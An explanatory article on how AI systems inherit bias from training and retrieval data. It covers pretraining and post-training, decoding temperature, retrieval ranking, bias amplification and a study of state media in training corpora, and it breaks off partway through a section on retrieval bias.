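# Bias inherited from training and retrieval data, and where it can be corrected

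## What inherited bias is and where a system can be corrected

Inherited bias is a systematic skew in an AI system's output that comes from its training data or from the documents it looks up. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from enormous collections of text, and image generators learn from pictures with captions. These collections hold more writing by and about some groups than others, and they repeat the stereotypes and opinions of the people who wrote them. Many systems also look up documents when they answer a question, and those documents have their own skews.

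Under that definition, a skew has to recur in the same direction over many answers, so one offensive or mistaken answer does not qualify. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (Görge, Gannamaneni et al., 2025) separates data bias, a property of a text collection, from model bias, a property of what a model produces after training on that collection. Model bias can also have other causes, and the survey *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi et al., 2023) describes several. The training procedure can make a skew larger than it was in the data (bias amplification), developers can tune a model toward a test that represents only some of its users, and a company can use a system for something it wasn't designed to do.

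### Four kinds of bias

A group is under-represented when it appears less often than some standard requires. For example, in *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026), researchers asked models directly which gender they associated with a role, and the answers roughly matched surveys of people in four countries. When the researchers asked for a piece of media with a protagonist in the same role, the models chose men more often, at a rate close to the roughly 75% male share in film and television.

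A stereotyped association ties a group to a trait. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) found that women were represented as younger than men across occupations, although the US Census shows no systematic age difference between women and men in the workforce. In an article for the University of California, Walsh reports that the study covered 1.4 million images and videos plus nine language models, and that the distortion was strongest in high-status, high-earning occupations. Counting how often women and men appear would not reveal this distortion, because a collection could show both equally often and still make the women too young.

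Slanted opinions favor one position on an issue. Suppose users ask a chatbot whether their country should build nuclear power stations, and it regularly gives one side four developed arguments and the other a single line, because the first side wrote most of the text it learned from. The answer can sway readers toward that side even if it doesn't insult anyone or leave anyone out.

Unequal decisions arise when a system scores, sorts or selects people. Guilbeault's team also had ChatGPT write nearly 40,000 résumés. It made the women 1.6 years younger than the men, with less work experience, and it rated older male applicants as more qualified, according to Walsh. Stanford University (2025) adds that older men received the higher ratings even when the résumés started from the same information. In the terms Gallegos and colleagues use, the ratings would be allocational harms, which concern who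 gets resources and opportunities, and the age stereotype would be a representational harm, which concerns how a system portrays a group. They note that representational harms can contribute to allocational ones. The résumés could have this effect, since an applicant whom the model has made younger and less experienced looks less qualified.

The kind of bias also affects what a correction can act on. An explicit stereotype can appear in a single sentence, which a filter can find and delete. Görge and colleagues point out that under-representation exists only across a whole collection, so there may be no individual sentence to remove.

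### Pretraining and post-training

Pretraining is the first and largest training stage. A language model works through a huge corpus and adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to better predict each next piece of text. Some models that handle images learn instead to match pictures to text. Olmo 3, whose makers published all of its training data, went through up to 5.9 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). A trained language model assigns a probability to any sentence, which can reveal a stereotype. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent" instead of "lazy". A model that consistently gives the stereotyped version the higher probability has picked up the association.

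Pretraining teaches a model to continue text, not to answer questions helpfully. Post-training is later training on example answers and on human or automated preferences, and it shapes how the model responds. Olmo 3's post-training combined imitation of example answers, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a reward strengthens the good ones. Post-training the larger version took about 9 days, compared with about 47 for everything before it. Despite being shorter, post-training can still change a bias. *From Leniency to Suspicion* (2026) tracks models that judge whether social media posts are true, and finds that one widely reused post-training recipe turned a slight leniency toward working-class posters into slight suspicion. The change happened while the model was learning from example chats, and other recipes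 may have different effects.

### Retrieval-augmented generation, step by step

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system fetches documents relevant to a question and gives them to the model with the question. The model can then draw on material missing from its weights, such as a client's files or yesterday's news.

The process starts with the retrieval corpus, the collection of documents that the system searches. Before anyone asks a question, software splits these documents into passages, or chunks. The simplest method cuts at a fixed length with some overlap. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that this can break a text off mid-thought. A separate model, the embedder, then turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers. Passages that the embedder treats as similar get vectors that point in similar directions, and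 an index stores the vectors.

When a question arrives, the same embedder turns it into a vector $q$, and the system ranks every passage vector $d$ by its closeness to $q$. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

The system keeps only the few passages it ranks highest. Many systems rank twice, with a fast first search and then a reranker, a second model that scores the candidates more carefully. In *Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Park, Rong and colleagues, 2026), the first search returns 30 documents and the reranker keeps five. The system then puts the selected passages and the question into the prompt, the text that the language model receives, and the model writes its answer from both.

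Kim, Pasini and Tonella (2026), in *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage*, give an example in which a user asks by what percentage a company's revenue grew from 2023 to 2024. The system retrieves three passages: revenue was $8 million in 2023, revenue was $10 million in 2024, and the company has its headquarters in Zurich. The Zurich passage is irrelevant, but the other two are enough to calculate the answer, 25%. If one of the revenue passages had ranked fourth, the model could not have calculated the figure from the passages it received. The same cut-off matters for bias, because a corpus may contain balanced material on a question while the few passages that reach the prompt all lean one way.

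Tang and colleagues explain that in newer, agentic RAG systems, the model chooses whether to search, how to word the query, which source to use and when to stop. Associations the model learned in training can then influence which documents it retrieves, which makes it harder to separate training bias from retrieval bias.

### Five points of intervention

Going from the source data toward the answer, there are five places where someone can try to correct a bias.

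1. **Training data.** Developers can filter, rebalance or rewrite the corpus before pretraining. They already do a lot of this for other reasons. The Olmo 3 team kept only English documents from its academic PDFs, and it chose the mix of web topics that promised the best results on test tasks, which sharply raised the share of science and software. Choices like these aim at capability, but they also settle whose writing the model learns from.
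2. **Post-training.** Developers can change the example answers, the preferences or the rewards.
3. **Retrieval corpus.** Whoever runs a RAG system can add, remove or rewrite documents without touching the model.
4. **Ranking.** A different embedder or reranker can bring different passages from the same corpus into the prompt.
5. **Output.** An operator can put instructions in the prompt, alter how the system picks words from the model's probabilities, or check and edit the finished answer.

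Two broader terms group some of these. The data layer is the training data and the retrieval corpus, which people can filter, rebalance or rewrite. The output layer is everything that acts on answers without changing the source data or the weights. It includes prompts, decoding rules (how the system picks words), activation steering (adjusting the model's internal signals while it runs), decision thresholds (such as the score above which a system accepts an applicant) and output filters.

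A choice between "data" and "output" therefore leaves out the stages in between. Ranking is the clearer example. Park and colleagues change which evidence reaches the answering model by retraining only the reranker. They leave the corpus, the first search and the answering model unchanged, and they don't edit the answers.

Post-training is also hard to classify, because it uses data to change outputs. Its examples are training data, and people can filter or rewrite them like any other text. But developers write or select them to get certain answers, and training on them changes the weights. Researchers classify it differently. Görge and colleagues count the datasets for this later training as part of the data phase. Gallegos and colleagues put methods that update the weights in a separate "in-training" category, and they group prompts with training data because both are inputs, although a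 prompt leaves the weights unchanged. In practice, the label is of limited help in correcting a bias, because people can trace the bias to a dataset without knowing which examples to remove. *From Leniency to Suspicion* traced the shift to the stage that uses example chats, but a word-level search of those chats found that lower-status jobs were rare, and the paper concluded that the cause was probably diffuse. Retraining with and without the suspect examples would be the decisive test, which the paper left for future work.

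### Target distributions

Each of these interventions requires someone to choose a target distribution, which is the pattern of outputs they would count as unbiased. People can reasonably choose different ones. For example, about 92% of dental assistants in the US are women. When a model writes about dental assistants, some people may want 92% of them to be women, and others may want half.

Shrestha and Srinivasan (2025), in *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions*, build this choice into their definition of bias. For each occupation they estimate the model's split between male and female words, $p_{\text{pred}}$, and measure its distance from a chosen target, $p_{\text{true}}$:

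$$D=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{g\in\{\text{male},\,\text{female}\}} p_{\text{true}}(g)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{true}}(g)}{p_{\text{pred}}(g)}$$

A score of zero means that the model matches the target. A model that split dental assistants 50-50 between men and women would score zero against a target of equal shares, and about 0.21 against the labour statistics. Averaged over occupations, a small Llama model (from Meta's openly downloadable family) scored 0.0004 against equal shares and 0.123 against US labour statistics. The same model therefore had practically no gender bias to correct by the equal-shares standard, but plenty by the other.

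Shrestha and Srinivasan calculate the model's split from its scores for whole template sentences. A single gendered word may change such a score only a little, so a near-even split may be easy to get. A near-even split also does not show that the model would write stories with equal numbers of men and women.

The four kinds of bias similarly depend on a target, even when it is unstated. The finding that models make women too young uses the Census as its standard. The résumé finding rests on the assumption that equal information should earn equal ratings. Models that write 75% male protagonists match film and television quite closely, and they count as biased only if film and television are the wrong target. Choosing a target is even harder for opinions. It could be equal space for each camp, shares that follow public opinion (which requires choosing a country), or weight according to the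 evidence. Gallegos and colleagues conclude that there is no universal specification of fairness, and some measures conflict.

Once a target distribution is fixed, we can ask precisely where to correct one kind of inherited bias in one system. Changing the data layer alone might bring the answers to the target, or it might be enough to change the output layer and leave the weights and documents as they are. The correction might instead require work at several of the five points, including post-training and ranking, which don't fit cleanly into either layer.

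Testing a claim that bias can be corrected at one layer requires changing that layer, keeping the rest of the system fixed, and measuring the system's answers, because cleaner data is only a means to less biased answers. The test also has to include kinds of prompts that the correction didn't target. The models that matched public surveys when researchers asked them directly, but filled their scripts with men, would have passed any test made up only of direct questions.

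## How training turns skewed data into a biased model

### Why prediction reproduces frequencies

At each step of pretraining, a language model gives every possible next word a probability. (Strictly, it predicts tokens, but words are enough for this example.) The training software then calculates a loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives about 2.30. Training lowers the average loss over the corpus.

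Suppose that "the engineer said" occurs many times in a corpus, and that the next word is "he" in 90% of cases and "she" in the rest. If the model gives "he" a probability of $p$ and "she" the remaining $1-p$, its average loss is

$$L(p)=-0.9\,\ln p-0.1\,\ln(1-p)$$

The loss is lowest, at 0.325, where its slope is zero, which happens when $0.9/p=0.1/(1-p)$, so $p=0.9$. By this measure, a model that split the probability evenly between the pronouns would be a worse predictor, with a loss of 0.693. A model that gave "he" 99% would have a loss of 0.470. Training therefore moves the model toward the frequency in the corpus, whether $p$ starts above or below it.

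The 90% in this calculation is a share of sentences, not of engineers. It could be high because most engineers are men, because journalists quote male engineers more often, or because much of the text is old, and the loss is the same in each case.

An exact phrase rarely appears often enough in the training data for a model to learn from it alone, so the model combines what it has learned from similar contexts. Its predictions also depend on the rest of the text. If the previous sentence names the engineer as Maria, "she" becomes far more likely. The skew in the corpus matters most when the prompt leaves the gender open, as in a request for a short story about an engineer.

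### How decoding can amplify a skew

Many decoding rules use a setting called temperature, $T$, which reshapes the model's probabilities before the system draws a word at random:

$$p'_i=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay as they are. At 0.5, the formula squares each one and rescales them to add up to 1. For the engineer, that gives $0.81/(0.81+0.01)$, or about 98.8% "he". Some systems skip the random draw and always take the most likely word, so they would always call the engineer "he". The table also shows the arithmetic for a milder skew.

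| Decoding rule | "He" if the model gives it 90% | "He" if the model gives it 60% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature 2 | 75.0% | 55.1% |
| Temperature 1 | 90.0% | 60.0% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 98.8% | 69.2% |
| Always the likeliest word | 100% | 100% |

So a system can amplify a skew even if the model matches its corpus perfectly, and an operator can undo that amplification without changing the data or the weights. Reducing the skew below the level in the corpus is harder. A temperature above 1 brings the pronouns closer to an even split, but it also evens out the probabilities for every other word choice in the sentence, which makes nonsense more likely.

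Operators usually have good reasons for using a low temperature, since it makes text more predictable. But at a low temperature, a test based on probabilities taken directly from the model can understate the skew that users see.

### When the associations form

Some developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during training. Yahia and colleagues tested more than 780 checkpoints on sentence pairs like the one about lazy and diligent Italians. Their bias score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, so 50% means no overall preference.

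The associations form early in pretraining. An untrained copy of the smallest OLMo 2 model, which has about a billion weights, gave the more stereotypical sentence a higher probability in 46% of the 1,677 sentence pairs in the CrowS-Pairs test. The score passed 50% after 3,000 training steps and reached 56% after 10,000 and 58% after 20,000. The steep rise ended within 130,000 steps, or about 6.8% of pretraining. The overall score then stayed fairly flat through the rest of pretraining and through post-training, though some types of bias shifted a little.

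To connect the scores with the corpus, Yahia and colleagues counted how often the words in each pair occur near each other. They used pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two words $u$ and $v$ occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(u,v)=\log_2\frac{P(u,v)}{P(u)\,P(v)}$$

For the Italian example, the researchers took the value for "Italy" and "lazy" appearing within 40 words of each other and subtracted the value for "Italy" and "diligent". They then tested whether models showed a stronger stereotyped preference for pairs with a larger difference, after adjusting for word frequency and sentence length. Untrained models showed no such relationship. It appeared by training step 2,000 in both model families they examined this way, and post-training largely preserved it.

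The models were learning English over the same period. Across OLMo 2 checkpoints, the CrowS-Pairs score correlated at between 0.89 and 0.96 with performance on a test of predicting the last word of a passage. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because any two quantities that rise quickly and then level off will correlate strongly. The word counts are more informative because they explain differences between sentence pairs at the same point in training. Both results fit the account above, in which a model learns to associate "Italy" with "lazy" the same way it learns any other words that tend to occur together. If that account is right, stopping training early enough to avoid the stereotypes would leave a model that doesn't yet write well.

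### How much post-training changes

Even if the score stayed flat, post-training might have replaced one mechanism inside the model with another. Yahia and colleagues looked for this with activation patching, which copies internal signals from one run of a model into another. They first ran the model normally and recorded its signals. In a second run, they added noise to the word that names the group, such as "Italy", to disrupt the cue for the stereotype. They then restored the original signals one location at a time and measured how much of the stereotyped preference came back.

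In three small models, the same layers and word positions mattered to the preference before and after post-training. Signals taken from the pretrained version and inserted into the post-trained version, or the other way round, restored about as much of the preference as the model's own signals. Post-training evidently changed the internal representation so little that the two versions were interchangeable.

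It did change the strength of some preferences, though not in a consistent direction. For stereotypes about professions, the preference grew by 14.1% in OLMo 2 and 9.7% in Qwen2.5, but shrank by 8.9% in Llama 3.2. For stereotypes about race, it fell slightly in all three models.

Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective debiasing requires work during pretraining. Their evidence supports a narrower claim, because they studied only ordinary post-training recipes, and one designed to remove these stereotypes might do better. The patching experiments covered only models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights, and no model in the study had more than 13 billion. A chatbot may also give a stereotyped sentence a fairly high probability yet decline to write it when asked.

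An experiment on cognitive biases also supports the importance of pretraining. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, studied 32 of these biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". To separate the effect of pretraining from that of later training, they trained two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own set of example instructions and answers and, separately, on the other model's set. The resulting bias scores grouped better by pretrained model than by example set.

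However, post-training had a large effect on individual scores. One test measures, on a scale from -1 to 1, how much a model's prior beliefs affect its judgment of whether an argument is valid. Both pretrained models scored close to zero. After the original post-training, OLMo scored -0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. Itzhak and colleagues interpret such changes as post-training bringing out latent tendencies from pretraining. That is plausible, but their two models also differ in architecture, so the experiment doesn't isolate the pretraining data from the rest of the pretrained model. These changes, together with the shift against working-class posters that *From Leniency to Suspicion* traced to example chats, are a reason not to treat post-training as harmless.

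### Gender in image datasets and image models

Researchers long lacked demographic data for images, because the big datasets don't record who is in the pictures. LAION-400M is a public collection of about 400 million web images with captions. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used a chain of models to find the people in it and label their perceived gender and race or ethnicity, which produced labels for almost 200 million depictions of people.

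About 42% of these showed men and 35% showed women, and the labels for the rest were mostly unclear. White people were about four times as common as the next largest group, Black people. The researchers then collected the images whose captions contained any of 63 crime-related words. Compared with the dataset as a whole, the share of men in this set was 57% higher, the share of Black people was 51% higher, and the share of people the software labelled Middle Eastern was 206% higher, or roughly triple. The share of white people was 22% lower. The race labels are rough. Two human annotators agreed with the software only slightly less than they agreed with each other, which reflects the difficulty of the task as much as the quality of the software.

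Girrbach and colleagues then tested whether such counts predict what models do. They used thousands of words for social roles and traits, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", and calculated for each one how often its captions accompanied pictures of women rather than men. They measured the same association in two kinds of model:

- CLIP matches images to text by turning both into vectors. For each word, the researchers compared its average similarity to pictures of women with its average similarity to pictures of men.
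- Stable Diffusion generates images. They asked it for pictures of each role, aiming for 100 usable ones, and counted the women.

A straight line fitted to the results accounted for 57% to 71% of the variation in one CLIP model's bias, depending on the test pictures, and about 64% in Stable Diffusion's. The versions of Stable Diffusion had trained on parts of a larger sister dataset, which the researchers expected to be similar. The researchers summarize these results as 60 to 70% of gender bias. They could not reach a conclusion about race because too few captions combined the tested words with people who weren't white.

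The 60 to 70% measures how well the dataset predicts which words lean more toward women or men than others. It doesn't measure how much of the bias comes from the data and how much from the model. If a generator doubled every word's distance from an even split, the line would fit perfectly even though the model had amplified every skew. The other 30 to 40% may not come from the model either. Girrbach and colleagues point out that a word can pick up an association indirectly, by often occurring with a second word that itself occurs with women, and their counts leave this out. Using a curve instead of a straight line improved the fit by only one to three percentage points.

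### Political opinions

Opinions are harder to count than pronouns because an article can express one without using any telltale word. For *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues sampled documents from the training data of three open model families and had language models label each one as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. They checked the labels against human judgments and found that the labelling models missed left-leaning articles more often than right-leaning ones, so the true imbalance may be larger than the figures below.

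| Training data | Politically slanted documents | Left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Olmo 3, main pretraining | 6.0% | 1.77 |
| Olmo 3, late pretraining | 4.9% | 1.66 |
| Falcon 2, pretraining | 4.5% | 2.27 |
| Pythia, pretraining | 6.2% | 2.55 |
| Olmo 3, example answers | 2.6% | 6.28 |
| Olmo 3, pairs of better and worse answers | 2.3% | 4.46 |

The post-training data therefore contains less political content, but that content leans more to one side. Whether any of these ratios is a bias depends on the target distribution, and Ceron and colleagues do not argue for equal shares.

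They next compared the data with the models on eight policy issues, such as migration and the welfare state. For the data, they subtracted the number of documents opposing a policy from the number supporting it and divided by the total of both. For the models, they collected responses to 239 statements from voting advice tools in seven European countries, such as one that childcare should be free for at least three days a week. Models' answers can change with the wording, so they collected 2,160 answers to each statement, using paraphrases, reversed versions and different instructions.

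The models' stances correlated with the datasets' stances at 0.88 on average. For Pythia the correlation was 0.66, which was not statistically significant, partly because the model gave many invalid answers. Most of the datasets had their weakest stance on law and order, and so did most of the models.

Ceron and colleagues describe this relationship as associative, not causal. The stances in the four pretraining datasets correlated with each other at 0.96 on average, so a model's opinions would correlate strongly even with a dataset it had never seen. The match therefore doesn't show that a particular model took its opinions from its own data. The correlation is also calculated from only eight points.

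The correlation rose only slightly between the stages, from 0.91 for the pretrained Olmo 3 and its late pretraining data to 0.96 for the model after training on example answers. The researchers take this as a sign that pretraining had already set the direction of the model's opinions. But the correlation is little guide to how strong those opinions are, because it would stay the same if every opinion doubled in strength. The more one-sided post-training data might have strengthened them in this way, and testing this would require retraining the model on more balanced examples.

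### State media in the training data

The best evidence that data causes a political slant comes from an experiment that changed the data. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) combines six studies, most of them about China, to test whether governments that control their countries' media also influence what language models say.

The researchers first compared the Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open multilingual training dataset, with two collections of text that the Chinese state had scripted or curated, looking for shared five-word sequences. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part. Matches with state media were about 41 times as common as matches with Chinese-language Wikipedia. Up to 24% of documents that mention political leaders or institutions matched.

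Most readers would not recognize all of this text as official. *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026), a summary from Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs, quotes researcher Brandon Stewart on how the same phrasing passes through newspapers, apps, reposts and ordinary web pages. A developer who blocked state newspapers' websites would therefore miss many copies.

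Companies don't publish the training data of their commercial models, so the team tested whether these models could complete distinctive phrases from state media. Given the first half of a phrase, the models produced the expected second half in 3 to 10% of cases, at least as often as they did for phrases from the general web. Their training data almost certainly included such text, but this result doesn't show how much.

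The researchers continued pretraining Llama 2 13B on state media and compared its answers about Chinese leaders, institutions and politics with those of the original model. With only 6,400 additional documents, the retrained model gave the more pro-government answer nearly 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. If the documents had made no difference, that share would have been about half at most.

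In Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, researchers asked the model in Chinese whether China is an autocracy. Before the extra training, the model called China an autocratic country with power concentrated in the central government. Afterward, it answered that China was not autocratic and that its socialist system was a form of democracy.

Because the two versions differ only in the additional training, the comparison is evidence that this training caused the shift in answers. Princeton SPIA reports that the state-scripted news shifted the answers more than other Chinese text did, so not just any Chinese text would have the same effect. The effect carried over into other languages, especially those with similar writing systems, so an operator who works in only one language can still end up with a model slanted by text in another.

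The size of the effect is less certain. Good Authority cautions that recently added documents influence a model more than earlier ones, and the experiment added its 6,400 documents after the model had finished its normal pretraining. The same documents scattered through trillions of words might do much less, although the real datasets also contain far more than 6,400 such documents. The experiment also did not include the post-training that a commercial chatbot goes through.

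The remaining three studies are audits of commercial models, and their evidence is correlational. The researchers asked the same questions about China in Chinese and in English. In a blinded comparison, nine annotators rated the Chinese answer more favorable to China in 75.3% of cases. The pattern also held for real users' questions and for questions about Russia and North Korea.

The last audit covered 37 countries that each have a dominant language and are home to most of its speakers. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* that the researchers compared the models' answers with scores from the World Press Freedom Index. The models favored the government more in the country's own language than in English where the press was less free, but there was little difference where it was freer. The models in the published paper are now out of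 date, but the team repeated its analyses on newer ones, and Good Authority reports the same pattern for GPT-5.5 across 38 countries.

Other things could produce these differences between languages. People who write in Chinese may hold different views of China from people who write in English, even without censorship. Developers may have used different post-training examples in each language. Countries with little press freedom also tend to differ from others in wealth and in how much their citizens publish online. The audits can't separate these explanations, but they add to the experiment by showing that commercial models behave in a way consistent with the same mechanism. Hendrix notes that the researchers suspect a side effect of how companies train models rather than deliberate manipulation, but worry that governments may try to manipulate models in future.

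### Bias amplification

A model can also be more biased than its training data. Researchers noticed this in image recognition well before chatbots became common. Zhao (2017) reported in *Men Also Like Shopping* that cooking was over 33% more likely to involve women than men in a set of training images. In the output of a model trained on those images, the disparity was 68%.

*Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) gives an example of how a model can amplify a skew in its data. Imagine 80 pictures, 40 of women and 40 of men. Thirty of the women are painting and ten aren't, and the numbers are reversed for the men. Suppose a model can easily tell women from men but can't make out the paintbrush. Its best strategy is to label every woman as painting and every man as not painting, which is right in 60 of the 80 cases. The model then labels 100% of the women as painting,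 although only 75% are. The same arithmetic applies to a language model that always picks the most likely pronoun.

Formally, bias amplification for a group $a$ and a label $t$ is the difference between the predicted and the actual rate:

$$\Delta_{at}=P(\hat{T}_t=1\mid A_a=1)-P(T_t=1\mid A_a=1)$$

Here $A_a=1$ means the picture shows someone from the group, $T_t=1$ means the label is correct, and $\hat{T}_t=1$ means the model applied it. For the women in the example, the difference is 0.25. The full measure reverses the sign of the difference when the group has the label less often than average, so a positive total always means the association is stronger in the model's predictions than in the data.

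Such a gap depends heavily on decision thresholds. Wang and Russakovsky reanalyzed the predictions from Zhao's study and found that the model labelled 75.6% of the people as men, although the true figure was 71.2%. Without changing the data or weights, they adjusted the threshold until the model predicted the right overall share. The amplification score fell from 0.040 to 0.001, whereas the more elaborate correction in the original paper had reduced it only to 0.021. They also criticized the score because it treated ovens as associated with men merely because the dataset has about two and a half times as many men as women. A score near zero therefore doesn't prove that no amplification remained.

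In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022), Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues investigated when amplification occurs by creating a bias they could control. They divided images from standard collections into two classes and inverted some of them. Inversion is easy to see and unrelated to what an image shows. The researchers could set how strongly it was associated with one class by choosing what share of each class to invert, for example 20% of one and 80% of the other.

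When inversion was equally common in both classes, there was no bias to amplify. At intermediate levels, the models consistently amplified the bias. When inversion predicted the class perfectly, the bias was already at its maximum. In real datasets, balancing one attribute may not remove the bias, because other features can still reveal the group.

Even with the same data, amplification depended on the model and how it was trained. Very small networks amplified the bias a lot, probably because they relied on the easiest feature available. Medium-sized networks amplified it less, and the largest amplified it somewhat more than the medium-sized ones. Early in training, models amplified the bias heavily if the group was easier to recognize than the class, and dampened it if the class was easier to recognize. Minimizing amplification also took more regularization (a technique that keeps weights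 small) than maximizing accuracy did, so a developer who tunes only for accuracy could end up with more bias than necessary.

These networks show that the same biased data can lead to different amounts of bias. But they were tiny by today's standards and sorted images into two classes, so we can't use them to estimate how much a modern chatbot amplifies bias.

### Chance, and text written by models

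Two models with the same data and design can still differ, because training involves chance. A number called the random seed sets a model's starting weights and the order of its training examples. Yahia and colleagues compared ten versions of one Pythia model that differed only in their seeds. The overall CrowS-Pairs scores ranged over 3.94 percentage points, but the scores for stereotypes about physical appearance ranged over 19.44 points.

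The larger number, 19.44 points, corresponds to only 14 pairs, because the test has just 72 pairs about physical appearance. Small differences in probability could flip that many, and part of the spread is probably noise in the test. But Wang and Russakovsky also found that seeds appear to affect fairness more than accuracy, and Itzhak and colleagues found slightly more variation in biases than in abilities such as factual knowledge. A developer who retrains a model once on cleaner data and sees a modest improvement may therefore just have had a lucky seed. Deliberately choosing a lucky seed doesn't work well, because in the Pythia comparison different seeds came closest to 50% on different tests.

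Models also increasingly learn from text that other models wrote, so the skew added by decoding can enter later training data. In the engineer example, the human corpus uses "he" 90% of the time. A first model that matches this figure and samples at a temperature of 0.5 will write "he" 98.8% of the time. If half the sentences about engineers in the next corpus come from this model, and the other half come from humans who still use "he" 90% of the time, the overall share rises to about 94%. A second model that matches the new corpus and uses the same temperature will write "he" 99.6% of the time.

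This calculation assumes that nobody filters the generated text or asks the first model for more variety. Sampling at a temperature of 1 would keep the share at 90%. The example shows why it can be hard to tell afterwards where a skew came from. An auditor of the second corpus would find 94% "he" and might reasonably call it a data bias, although the increase from 90% came from a decoding setting.

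### The dispute over whether bias is "a data problem"

Many people in machine learning have called bias a data problem, meaning that a model reflects its training data and that better data is the remedy. Much of the evidence above supports this view. The loss function rewards matching the corpus, stereotyped preferences track word counts, and adding state media to the training data changed a model's political answers. In the experiments by Hall and colleagues, models had no bias to amplify until the researchers added one to the data.

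Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, argued against this view in *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"* (2021). She wrote that work on the data can't be enough, because real-world data is messy and nobody can reliably foresee every feature that might cause bias. The gender and race labels for LAION-400M show how much work it takes to check even two attributes, and the race labels are still uncertain.

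Hooker argues that designers make choices that cause or worsen bias, such as how long to train. A model generally learns common patterns before rare ones, so if a developer stops training early, the model may be accurate for the majority but inaccurate for a small group. Another such choice is using differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can influence a model. The model's accuracy for a group with few records depends more on each record, so it can fall further. In either case, average accuracy may barely change because the group is small.

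In both examples, the harmed group is rare in the data, so the early stop and the privacy technique would do less damage if the developer collected more records from that group. That isn't always feasible, because some groups are small in the population too. And if two developers use the same records but only one of their models harms the group, the difference between the models can't come from the records. Wang and Russakovsky make the same point about amplification, which they say "cannot be solely attributed to the dataset".

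The disagreement is partly about whether "data problem" means that a skew originates in the data or that it should be fixed there. The evidence for the first claim is much stronger. The state-media experiment shows that adding slanted text creates a slant, but not that removing such text from an entire pretraining corpus would take the slant away. The word-count, image and political studies didn't remove any data. Yahia and colleagues did compare models with different mixes of data, and found that some types of bias fell while others rose.

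There is also no general answer to how much of a bias is due to the data, because the causes interact. With 90% "he" in the corpus and a temperature of 0.5, the system writes "he" 98.8% of the time. If the target is an even split, balancing the corpus is enough, since squaring equal probabilities leaves them equal. If the target is to match the corpus, setting the temperature to 1 is enough. But if the target is 75% and a developer rewrites the corpus until "he" follows in 75% of cases, the system will still write "he" 90% of the time at a temperature of 0.5. The corpus would need about 63% "he" to produce 75% in the answers, and the developer could work that out only by knowing which temperature someone else will later choose.

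## How retrieved documents bias an answer

In a retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system, retrieved documents can bias an answer even if the training data was balanced. They can introduce a skew that the model didn't learn in training, or strengthen or weaken one that it did. The effect depends on what the corpus contains, which passages reach the prompt, and how closely the model follows them.

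### From the corpus to the prompt

The parts of a RAG system can be biased in opposite directions. *Mitigating Bias in RAG* (Kim, Springer and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for the name of a famous singer. If the corpus has more articles about female singers, the system is more likely to retrieve one about Whitney Houston, but an embedder biased toward men may still rank one about Michael Jackson first.

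One experiment started with 352 passages, half about men and half about women, and varied the proportions to isolate the effect of the corpus. With an ordinary embedder, the gender balance of Llama 405B's answers changed linearly with that of the corpus.

The choice of retriever matters too. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does RAG Introduce Unfairness in LLMs?*, asked systems which of two people was relevant to a topic such as agriculture. The options were the woman, the man, both, neither, or not enough information. When both people were relevant, the researchers compared how often a system named only the woman with how often it named only the man. They tried three retrievers on the same Wikipedia articles:

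- BM25, which matches words instead of comparing vectors, tilted the answers toward women.
- E5-base, an embedder, came closest to balance.
- E5-large, a bigger version of the same embedder, tilted them toward men. It ranked the relevant documents about women lower than those about men, whereas in one comparison E5-base had done the opposite.

Wu and colleagues also varied the other components. Some systems have a refiner, which condenses or improves the retrieved text, and some have a judger, which decides whether to retrieve at all. Neither made much difference. The retriever had the largest effect on both bias and accuracy. A larger answering model shifted the answers toward men but left accuracy about the same. This ranking comes from only one type of question, and the corpus was always Wikipedia, so we can't tell from it whether the retriever matters more than the corpus.

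Retrieving more passages reduced gender bias in most of these systems, which leaned toward women with one passage and were close to balanced with five. This helps only if the next few passages are more balanced than the first. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, most of the top eight documents still leaned heavily toward men or toward liberal views. The order of the passages can also affect the answer, since models rely more on passages in some positions than in others.

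### The linear relation

Kim and colleagues tried to predict the bias of a whole RAG system from the biases of its parts. They proposed a linear relation:

$$R_b=s\,E_b+L_b+\epsilon$$

All the biases are on the same scale. For gender, a text scores 1 if it is about a woman, -1 if it is about a man, and 0 if it is about both or neither. For politics, 1 means conservative and -1 means liberal. Each bias is an average over many questions:

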